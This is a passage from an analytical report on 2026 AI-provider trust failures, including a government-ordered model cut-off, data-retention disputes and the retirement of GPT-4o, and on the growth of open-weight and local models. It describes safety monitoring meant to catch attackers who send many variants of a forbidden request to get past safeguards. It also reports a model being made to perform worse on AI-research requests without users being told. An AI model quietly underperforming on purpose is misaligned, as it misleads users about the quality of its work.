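The immediate damage was probably small. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5. But they had had access for only three days and could return to the older Claude models they had used the week before. The order mattered mainly as a precedent. In Gordon (2026), *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised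 developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

A rough calculation shows why the same precedent can matter little to a company and a great deal to a government. Suppose a firm would lose $20,000 a week by falling back on an older model, and it thinks there is a 10% chance each year of a three-week cut-off. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 3 × $20,000 = $6,000 a year, or $500 a month, which would not pay for servers and the staff to run them. Suppose a health ministry thinks there is also a 10% chance each year of losing every American model for a year, at a cost of $200,000 a week. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 52 × $200,000 = $1.04 million a year, or about $87,000 a month, which could justify paying for a model that nobody abroad can switch off.

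Moving to another American company would do little to reduce the ministry's risk. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). T is therefore close to zero for a move from Claude to ChatGPT if the customer fears the US government.

### What governments announced and what they had done

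Politicians abroad responded by calling for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computing power that a country controls itself. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected reactions from across Europe. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that infrastructure controlled by others can be unplugged. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the cut-off a further step toward making such withdrawals normal.

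India had a similar debate. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reported proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to adopt open models. Japan, by contrast, suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity.

| Who | Move | Stage by mid-June 2026 | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Replaced Google search with Qwant | Done before the cut-off | A French company's service |
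| Germany, France and the Netherlands | Moved Microsoft off public-sector infrastructure | Reported as done before the cut-off, without figures | Not specified |
| South Korea | State-backed competition to develop Korean-language models | Already launched | Domestic models |
| European Commission | Plan to triple EU data center capacity in five to seven years | Proposed on June 3, before the cut-off | European cloud and AI companies |
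| India | Fund of $5 billion a year | Proposed after the cut-off | Domestic models |
| Japan | Use of OpenAI for cyber defense | Suggested after the cut-off | A rival American company |

The completed European moves all came before June and replaced search engines and office systems, which already had good substitutes. Europe has no equal substitute for Fable 5. The models from its strongest AI company, the French firm Mistral, lagged behind the American ones, though Mistral was reportedly negotiating to raise $3.5 billion. A in the inequality is therefore sharply negative for a European ministry that wants a European model.

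Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller models that need less computing power, since a lead of a few percentage points might not justify the cost of a race. Her argument is strong for routine work such as summarizing letters, but weaker for defending hospital networks against attackers who have the best models.

Investors expected Chinese companies to gain. Shares in Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the cut-off, but Z.ai had also just released a new version of its model. Gordon reported that the four most-used models on OpenRouter the previous week were all Chinese. Most of that week had passed before Anthropic switched anything off, so the cut-off cannot explain the ranking.

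### Why European offices could leave Microsoft

European governments worried about depending on American technology well before they depended on AI. According to Nolan, the EU relies on suppliers outside the bloc for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. The European Parliament stopped using Google over the collection of personal data, while the departures from Microsoft came from concern about relying on the United States.

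Public bodies can make such moves more easily than individuals because one decision applies to everyone. A clerk who gives up Microsoft Word alone has trouble with every document her colleagues send her. If her ministry replaces Word on every computer, her colleagues switch on the same day, and most of the network value N moves with them. The new program also becomes the default, so staff who give it no thought stay with it, as inattentive Google users stay with Google.

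A single decision can also undo the switch. Munich's city government spent about a decade moving some 15,000 computers from Windows to Linux, but in 2017 the council, under a different mayor, voted to return to Windows. A switch is more likely to last if purchasing rules require it and the budget pays for retraining and support, because a later council would then have to change more than one policy to reverse it.

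The European Commission's June proposals are weak by that standard. The technological sovereignty package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centers, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. Member states would decide how to enforce the rules. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who founded an initiative to promote European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had diluted it under pressure from Washington.

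### The dispute over zero data retention

Anthropic's largest customers had a separate complaint about Fable 5 before the government intervened. Many had zero data retention agreements, but on June 9 Anthropic began requiring those customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days if they wanted to use Fable or Mythos. Ordinary subscribers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their chats.

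Anthropic's reason for storing the data was that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each version may look harmless alone, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect the pattern. By default no employee could read the stored text, but a small group of reviewers could open conversations that the automated system flagged. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* noted that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

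Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 the day after the release while its lawyers studied the rule, according to Reuters, which cited The Verge. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report of similar limits at other companies. These companies changed their behavior, but they restricted only one supplier's newest models and did not end the relationship. For banks, health care providers and law firms, storing clients' data with Anthropic could breach their legal duties. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that many could not adopt the models at all.

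OpenAI made a competing offer on August 19. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep zero data retention for its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which works as follows:

1. A customer's software sends a prompt to OpenAI's model and receives the answer.
2. The prompt and answer go into storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI keeps no copy.
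3. Automated checks examine related requests together, looking for patterns such as repeated attempts to get around a safeguard.
4. If the checks find one, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it is, while the customer receives the full alert.
5. The customer can investigate and decide whether to show OpenAI the text, for example to appeal against a suspension.

Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because OpenAI keeps them for review and must report them by law. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with a key that only the customer has.

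Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described how far apart the two companies' terms then were. Anthropic narrowed the difference on September 1 with a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The company said it had designed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

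| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the stored text stays | Storage that the customer controls | The customer's own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft |
| Who receives a warning | OpenAI gets its type and severity, the customer gets the details | The customer, whose own staff review it |
| Who can use it | Approved customers of OpenAI's developer service | Eligible business customers |
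| Who is left out | Users of consumer ChatGPT plans | Consumers, and businesses that Anthropic has not approved |
| Stage reached in 2026 | Rollout began on September 22 | Public beta in November |

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that OpenAI's scheme excludes consumer plans. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, gives the start of the scheme's rollout. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) gives the stage of Anthropic's system.

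Anthropic changed its terms within 12 weeks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents the change as the result of conversations with customers, who did press the company a good deal. But they could also credibly threaten to leave, because OpenAI had just offered the terms they wanted. A few dozen banks and software companies buying on a large scale can make that threat more easily than millions of individuals who each pay $20 a month.

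### Why a company might still want its own machines

Neither system gives the customer control of the model. The model processes each prompt on computers that the AI company or its cloud partner runs, and storing the records elsewhere would not have kept Fable 5 working on June 12. The companies can also change the terms. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention, even for customers it has already approved. Willing adds that a promise not to store prompts does not determine which country's courts and government have power over the computers.

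Some executives also fear that AI companies will learn their trade secrets and compete with them. In July Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that businesses "pay for intelligence twice", once in money and once in the knowledge they reveal. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, gave a similar warning. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train on business customers' data without permission. Microsoft and Palantir could benefit from these fears, since Microsoft rents out servers on which companies can run other models and Palantir sells AI software to businesses and governments.

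According to Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, companies have begun to use "sovereign AI" for their own control over the technology. The term covers arrangements that leave them dependent on different parties. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt considers three of them:

- **Claude with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.** The bank keeps the records in its own Amazon account, but Anthropic's model does the work. Anthropic, or a government that can give it orders, can withdraw the model.
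- **An open-weight model on servers rented from Amazon.** No AI company can withdraw the model or see the prompts. Amazon can close the account, though, and the US government has power over Amazon.
- **An open-weight model on the bank's own servers.** The bank needs nobody's permission to keep running it. It has to buy the machines, hire people to maintain them, and handle security itself.

The second and third are both self-hosting, but only the third would protect the bank from an order to its cloud company. In the second case, unlike with Claude, the bank could copy the model's files to another host within days if it had kept a copy and the other host had room.

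The drawbacks explain why many companies discuss this more than they do it. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the cybersecurity advisory firm Optiv, told Forlini that a company doing it is "trading control for responsibility". It may also get a weaker model for tasks such as coding or financial analysis. Brooke Hopkins, founder of the voice AI company Coval, said her firm was talking a lot about data sovereignty, which is evidence only of interest.

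There is no good evidence that any company named in the retention dispute replaced Claude or GPT with a model on its own machines because of the dispute. Several of the best-known companies helped design Anthropic's new system. Wells Fargo's security chief, for example, belongs to the group Anthropic consulted. For a bank like that, the new terms removed much of the T that might have justified the cost of its own servers.

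### Researchers who could not get answers

Security researchers had a stronger reason to use local models because the companies' safeguards interfered with their work. Defenders often have to write a program that exploits a flaw to confirm the flaw is real, and an attacker would ask the model for the same program. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, compared the capability to a hammer, which can build or injure. OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted researchers looser limits, but Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said that even with this access the answers were inconsistent and the limits seemed to change from day to day.

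Thompson said this was pushing serious researchers toward models such as GLM that they could download and run without anyone's approval. An anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker said Anthropic's tools became almost useless outside its vetting program once they detected security work. The filter Anthropic added to get Fable 5 restored probably made this worse, since it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

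Paolo Stagno, the technology chief of the security firm CrowdFense, described a different motive. His team uses the leading commercial models to work out how a program functions, but it prefers local models for finding flaws and writing exploits, so that an undisclosed flaw does not leak into the cloud or into a future model's training. The team multihomes because Stagno's T is very large for prompts that could reveal a secret flaw and close to zero for the rest. A secret flaw loses its value as soon as someone else knows about it.

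These are the opinions of a handful of people, which Begeek summarized without counting how many researchers had changed models. Their reasons are convincing, though, and resemble those of the blogger patrick. Local models give this group an advantage that ordinary users do not get, since a weaker model that answers can be more useful for them than a stronger one that refuses.

In June, AI researchers discovered another restriction, described in the 319-page document that accompanied Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When users asked for help building advanced language models, Anthropic would limit how well the model worked, and it had not planned to tell them (quoted in Willison, 2026). A researcher who got a poor answer would have had no way to tell whether the question was hard or Anthropic had limited the model. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic should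 instead stop using its best model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic apologized within two days and said it would make the limits visible. Willison welcomed that but wanted the company to drop the restriction. The protest again changed the policy's terms but did not end it. A model on a researcher's own machine may be less capable, but nobody can degrade it without the researcher's knowledge.

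### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests in August 2025, but retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. Even before it was retired, users who chose it did not always get it. In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional or sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

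In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. That is about 42 times as many as Lai analyzed in the study of the first protest. Wu left out replies and reposts, wrote a set of categories, and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the retired model, sort the posts into them. GPT-4o mini first screened out posts with too little content, then separately classified each remaining post by its subject, its reasons for keeping GPT-4o and its demands.

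Besides access, people described in their posts how they used GPT-4o, how its behavior had changed, and how OpenAI had handled the model at each stage. Their reasons included the value of a long-running exchange, but many also judged the replacement inadequate or the decision unreasonable. Wu concludes that a newer version of a model does not necessarily replace the old one for the people who use it.

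The sample consists of people who chose to post under a protest hashtag, so it shows why they protested but not how common their reasons were among ChatGPT users or how many people left. Some of the protesters may have been among those who deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed the Pentagon contract, two weeks after it retired the model.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o failed the second time, and leaving OpenAI still didn't help. Developers could use a November 2024 version through OpenAI's paid API, but OpenAI removed the later version that ChatGPT users knew. Users could have kept a copy if OpenAI had published the weights, but running a different model on a laptop would not have given them the one they wanted.

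## The growth of open-weight models and where they run

Anyone who builds on an open-weight model can download a copy and keep it, which GPT-4o's defenders could not do. Use of these models grew greatly between early 2025 and mid-2026. The growth researchers have measured took place on hosting companies' servers, and price and quality explain it better than lost trust in the frontier providers does.

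### What OpenRouter measures

Most of the figures come from OpenRouter, the marketplace for developers that Fradkin studied. A developer sends OpenRouter a request that names a model, and OpenRouter forwards it to a company that runs that model. Customers pay that company's price, plus a 5.5% fee when they buy credits. Trying another model takes little more than changing a name in the program, so the switching cost S is close to zero. OpenRouter publishes each model's token count, so outsiders can compare closed and open-weight models in one place.

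OpenRouter handles only a tiny part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared its activity with an investment firm's estimate of business spending on AI models, Google's published token counts and estimates of OpenAI's revenue from developers. OpenRouter's share was between 0.3% and 1.06%, depending on the comparison. Its data don't include people who use the ChatGPT app, and large companies usually buy from a model's developer or a cloud company. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, report that Microsoft's Azure service processed 100 trillion tokens in one quarter of 2025, roughly what OpenRouter handled in the whole year.

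Many of OpenRouter's customers are start-ups and programmers who signed up to try different models, so Nagle and Yue think the data probably overstate the use of open-weight models among paying customers. But the data also leave out all models that people run on their own machines.

### Tokens and spending

Closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, the period Nagle and Yue studied, and brought in 96% of the spending. The two shares differ because open-weight models cost much less. Weighted by use, their price averaged about 16% of the closed models' price, or roughly a sixth. If open-weight models process a share *s* of the tokens at a fraction *r* of the closed price, their share of spending is

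**s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)**

With s = 0.207 and r = 0.157, this gives 3.9%, close to the 4.2% that Nagle and Yue observed.

Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, extended the measurement to July 2026 in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. He counted the closed models of four American companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The table's last column is the difference between Taboga's two totals.

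| Week beginning | All OpenRouter traffic, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four US labs | Their share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The four labs' share barely changed in 2025, then fell sharply between January and July 2026. Their traffic grew almost fortyfold over the whole period and nearly tripled in those six months, but traffic to all other models grew almost sixteenfold in the same six months. Those other models include closed ones from other companies, so their 77% share is an upper limit on the open-weight share.

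The labs probably lost a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. If the 2025 price gap still held in July 2026, the formula would give them about two thirds of spending with under a quarter of the tokens. If the gap had narrowed to three to one, they would have a little under half of spending. The gap may well have narrowed at the top of the market. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that month, cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 for Claude Fable 5.

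Token counts also give heavy weight to a few kinds of work. Programming accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors. The average request grew from under 2,000 tokens to more than 5,400 in about 20 months, as developers began handing whole codebases to AI agents. A company that moves one busy coding agent to an open-weight model can therefore shift more tokens than thousands of people switching chatbots.

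### Price, quality and trust

Price gives developers a reason to move to open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost 87 to 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. The main cause is competition between hosts. In September 2025, sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Taboga cites a developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and under 50 cents on DeepSeek. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

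But open-weight models were already this cheap in 2025, when the four labs' share hardly changed, so the later shift probably needed better models as well. Nagle and Yue measured how long the best open-weight model took to match the best closed one on a test of graduate-level science questions. The average delay fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model ability when it was released in July 2026. Aubakirova and colleagues found that use of open-weight models jumped when developers released strong new ones, and that the gains lasted beyond the first weeks.

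Some customers want a model they can alter, or one with fewer restrictions. Roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens in the same study. Open-weight models suit roleplay because users can adapt them to a character and because they often refuse fewer requests.

The open-weight share did not consistently rise after trust failures, as it should have if distrust had driven the growth. Demirer and colleagues show the share rising from about 25% of tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. The rise overlapped with the court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, which also covered developers on standard terms. But the fall began while that order was still in force, and just after Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats. Demirer and colleagues attribute the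 fall to popular closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that xAI gave away for a time.

This comparison is rough because researchers' estimates of the open-weight share differ. Nagle and Yue put it at 15 to 30% over the summer of 2025, and Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third late in the year. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that it stayed below 30%, which contradicts their chart. The teams may have classified models or counted free use differently.

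The four labs' share collapsed in a half-year that included both OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the 19 days without Fable 5. Taboga has no figures between January and July, so those events could have contributed. However, Chinese models already led OpenRouter's ranking before the cut-off could have had much effect. Before either event, Chinese open-weight models had grown from 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

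### Why many companies still pay more

Nagle and Yue pointed out that few customers took the cheaper option in 2025. That summer, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science test, by 75% to 67%, and on a coding test. It cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. Among models with similar prices and scores, open-weight ones were used 63 to 88% less than closed ones.

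To estimate what this cost customers, Nagle and Yue identified, for each week, the closed models that an open-weight model beat on both price and test scores. They then simulated moving all use of those closed models to the better alternatives. Customers would have spent about 70% less, saving $24.8 billion in 2025 in a market estimated at $35.1 billion.

The estimate considers only price and test scores, and Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have good reasons to care about other things. The tests may miss qualities such as reliability. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions to one model, may want a supplier it can sue, or may not know that a better model exists. Nagle and Yue list these explanations without testing them, so the $24.8 billion could be mostly waste or mostly the value of things the tests leave out.

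Some users seem attached to a brand. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly changed. On Azure, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most firms that used several still put over 90% of their tokens through one.

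Taboga argues that companies buy a service, and that the weights are only one part of it. For example, a law firm that downloads a model's weights to check contracts still needs software that feeds in the documents and recovers from errors, a connection to the firm's files, and a search system that finds current law. It also needs servers fast enough for forty lawyers, and a supplier that will sign an agreement on confidentiality and uptime. Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity within days of releasing Kimi K3, and paused new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one.

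The signed agreement matters most here because it is a form of trust that favors closed providers. A hospital that has lost some confidence in OpenAI can still hold it to a contract, but nobody is accountable for a model file downloaded from the internet. Hosting companies can sign contracts too, so closed providers have a greater advantage over self-hosting than over hosted open-weight models. Contracts also matter less to OpenRouter's customers, many of whom are developers who build the rest of the service themselves. That may be why they switched so quickly once open-weight models were good enough.

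Investors seem to have expected open-weight companies to take business mainly from one another. Z.ai's shares had risen more than 30% after the June cut-off, but they lost 35% between July 15 and 17, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Contracts tied to the future share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI fell 1.8% and 5.0%. Taboga warns that company earnings, a fall in chip stocks and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran also moved prices that week.

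### Chinese models in American companies

Like Lindy, other American companies have been moving work to Chinese models, and Taboga attributes the trend to large cost savings. Taboga gives no count of these companies and names none that moved because it distrusted an American AI company.

The risk to a company's data depends on who runs the model. Taboga notes that Chinese laws require companies to cooperate with state intelligence, which is a reason not to send trade secrets to Moonshot's own service. That reason does not apply when another company hosts a copy of the model, but Nagle and Yue met organizations that feared interception even when the model ran on their own machines. Some risks remain wherever the model runs, such as censored answers or hidden flaws from training, and checking for them takes expert work.

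Governments have mostly restricted the services. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal systems in February 2025, and the Czech government took a similar step that July. In the United States, a bill to stop federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries had not passed by August 2026. Taboga argues that blanket bans would cut Western firms off from cheap models and reduce competitive pressure on their own suppliers. A large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI labs, made the same case in an open letter in July 2026.

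### Why people run models at home

OpenRouter's data doesn't cover people who run models on their own computers. Their reasons are easiest to see on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running open-weight models. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues collected the forum's 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group the posts into 56 topics, selected the most discussed posts from the relevant topics, and closely analyzed 134 posts and 2,270 comments. One researcher labeled each comment by theme, and the team met regularly to discuss the labels.

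The reasons for and against local models come from 55 of those posts. Each count in this table is the number of times the researcher applied that label.

| Reasons to run a model locally | Count | Reasons not to | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building one's own tools | 219 | Closed services are easier to use | 61 |
| Keeping sensitive data private | 89 | Large data centers are cheaper per token | 54 |
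| Experimenting and learning | 46 | Most people prefer convenience to privacy | 22 |
| No extra charge on a computer one already owns | 27 | Closed models perform better | 11 |
| Objecting to censored models | 26 | | |
| Reliability | 24 | | |
| Working offline | 18 | | |
| Avoiding dependence on one supplier | 12 | | |

These figures come from threads that the researchers chose for their subject and popularity, not from a poll, and an especially talkative group could inflate any of them. Even so, people wrote far more about what they could build than about what a company had done to them.

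The comments on reliability come closest to describing a trust failure. One early ChatGPT user said OpenAI's updates "broke my workflows countless times" because prompts that had worked stopped working. On privacy, one member described using a model to support therapy patients, whose words they could not send to an outside company. Others wanted fiction or sexual roleplay that commercial models refuse to write.

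The members disagreed about cost, and both sides could be right. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another estimated that a new Apple laptop would have to run nonstop for six years to pay for itself. By the first member's figures, running a model at home saves $47.50 per billion tokens, so a $3,000 computer would pay for itself after about 63 billion tokens, which would take someone using a million tokens a day 173 years. Running a model at home saves money for people who already own the machine or who process very large amounts of text.

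Setting up the software also deterred people. One member compared it with installing the Firefox browser and gave up, calling it "a usability nightmare." Several said they compromised by keeping sensitive material on a local model and using ChatGPT for quick questions. Signal's new users showed the same multihoming when they continued to use WhatsApp.

Few of the forum's posts were about leaving a company. Of the roughly 29,000 posts that the software assigned a topic, it put only 89 under alternatives to ChatGPT, with titles such as "cancelled my gpt-4 acc today, looking for a replacement". The data end in January 2025, before any of the trust failures at AI companies described above, so the study can't show whether later scandals brought in people with different motives from earlier users.

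### Which models fit on a home computer

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in a computer's fast memory. The size of the weights in bytes is

**parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Hobbyists commonly compress, or quantize, them to 4 bits, which makes the model a little less accurate. A 27-billion-parameter model then takes up 13.5 gigabytes instead of 54. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits.

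| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest plausible machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 10 GB | A good laptop with 16 GB |
| A mid-sized open-weight model | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A gaming computer whose graphics card has 24 GB |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | A workstation with 96 to 128 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | A desktop Mac with 512 GB |
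| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three such Macs linked together, or a data center server |

The model also needs working memory for the conversation, and long documents can add several gigabytes, so the figure in the middle column has to be well below the machine's total memory.

A model's speed depends on how quickly the computer can read the parameters used for each token. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can produce at most about seven tokens a second from the 27-billion-parameter model, which takes up 13.5 gigabytes. A graphics card that reads ten times faster could reach about 74. Some large models are faster than their size suggests because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, but these change from token to token, so all of them must stay in memory.

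The most-used open-weight models on OpenRouter were mostly too large for a home computer. Aubakirova and colleagues classed models with under 15 billion parameters as small, and found that their share of open-weight tokens was falling while the shares of medium and large models grew. DeepSeek's models, the best known of which have 671 billion parameters, processed 14.4 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, more than twice as many as any other developer's open-weight models.

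### How many people use local models

Local models can run without sending usage data to anyone, so nobody has a central count of their use. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, and that total use of them may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a blog post from Mozilla.ai, makes the same point and suggests that people use small models privately for jobs such as translation and summaries. It offers no figures, and Mozilla.ai sells a tool for tracking this kind of use.

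In Zou's survey, at most 1.8% of users had a local model as their main assistant, which is the most useful limit on local use. On r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for enthusiasts, 61,408 people commented in the nearly two years that Lee and colleagues covered. ChatGPT had just under 400 million weekly users at the end of that period. If only one local user in a hundred commented there, local models would have had about six million users, or 1.5% of ChatGPT's number. The one in a hundred is a guess, but it shows that local use would be small beside ChatGPT even if the great majority of local users never commented.

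Download counts for open-weight models are much larger and are easy to misread. Most people get the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. If a software company tests its product 50 times a day and each test downloads a model again, the site could record 1,500 downloads a month with no new users. A hosting company, by contrast, might download a model once and serve a million people from that copy.

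Download counts also grow because enthusiasts keep trying new models. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research on Hugging Face which found that users switch models as soon as a better one appears. A person who tried twelve models in a year and kept one would add twelve to the total. Volunteers also publish compressed copies of popular models, which spreads one model's downloads over many pages. Download counts are therefore an even weaker measure of regular use than they were for Signal, where each download at least put the app on somebody's phone.

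### Decentralized computing networks

People whose computers are too small to run a good model could in principle pool them. In a network like Petals, each volunteer's machine holds some of the model's layers, and a request passes through all of them for each token. This is hard to do with the largest models. At 4 bits, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 59 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. If each card belongs to a different volunteer who is online 95% of the time, the chance that all 59 are available at once is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. If three volunteers hold each part, the chance that every part is available rises to 99%, but the network then needs 177 machines to reliably answer one request at a time.

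Running a large model across volunteers' homes would also be slow. If passing the data from one home to the next takes a twentieth of a second, each token takes about three seconds, and a 500-token answer takes 25 minutes. The hosted version of Kimi K3 that Taboga lists would finish the same answer in 15 seconds, and it was the slowest of the six models compared. Networks can speed this up by working on several tokens at once or by using fewer, larger machines, though fewer people could then take part. Smaller models avoid the problem because they fit on one volunteer's computer.

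Decentralized networks run by volunteers do not necessarily improve privacy, because the volunteers' machines have to process the request. A person who left ChatGPT to stop a company from seeing their questions might end up showing them to strangers. Newer networks such as Bittensor pay their operators in a cryptocurrency, which gives them a reason to stay online. The price of that currency reflects what investors expect, so it is a poor measure of how many people use the network for AI.

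None of the studies of OpenRouter separates decentralized hosts from ordinary companies, so their data don't show these networks' market share. Cooperation has worked better for tasks that people can do separately. Lee and colleagues describe a member of r/LocalLLaMA who published a modified model but could not afford to train larger versions. Other members donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared them with everyone.

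### How concentrated open-weight models are

Use of open-weight models is concentrated in a few model families. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests that passed through AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares and connects hosts, in the last quarter of 2025. Of the 16 model families in their chart, DeepSeek-V3/R1 received the most requests, at 32.0%, and the top five together received 87.4%. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, was 0.202, about what five families of equal size would give. The sample covers one company's customers, so these are not global market shares.

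Open-weight use on OpenRouter was similarly concentrated in the year to November 2025. Models from the ten largest open-weight developers processed 33.8 trillion tokens, of which DeepSeek's share was 43%. Five Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, together accounted for 69%. OpenAI ranked fifth with its open-weight gpt-oss models and Google ranked tenth, so part of the growth in open-weight use went to frontier providers. By late 2025 usage was more evenly spread, with no single model above a quarter of open-weight tokens.

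Concentration among developers matters less when many companies can run the same model. Of the 29 hosts on AI Ping's list, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. If one of them closed or raised its price, a customer could switch to another. Customers have less of this protection with less popular models. Demirer and colleagues counted 137 open-weight models on OpenRouter with only one host and 14 with ten or more. If a model's only host dropped it, customers would have to run it themselves or find someone else willing to host it.

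Changing hosts can take some work even for a popular model. Li and colleagues found that hosts of the same model differ in speed, how much text they accept at once and how they report errors, so a program that works with one may fail with another. Customers can also benefit from these differences. Choosing the host for each request cut the cost of one Qwen model by 38% compared with buying from its developer.

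Older models also stayed in use after their developers released new ones. Qwen2.5-72B still had a visible share of AI Ping's requests after several later Qwen models had come out, and newer DeepSeek versions did not fully replace V3 and R1. Li and colleagues suggest that a company that has tested a model and adjusted its software to it has little reason to change. With open weights, the customer can decide whether to switch, as long as some host still finds the old version worth running.

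## What each destination would mean for AI safety

Where people go after a trust failure affects how well anyone can prevent, notice and repair harm done with AI. Customers can keep running an old open-weight model that has a known safety flaw, and nobody has to install a corrected version if the developer publishes one. By contrast, when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 with a stronger filter against hacking requests, the filter applied to every user at once.

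### What happens to each safety function

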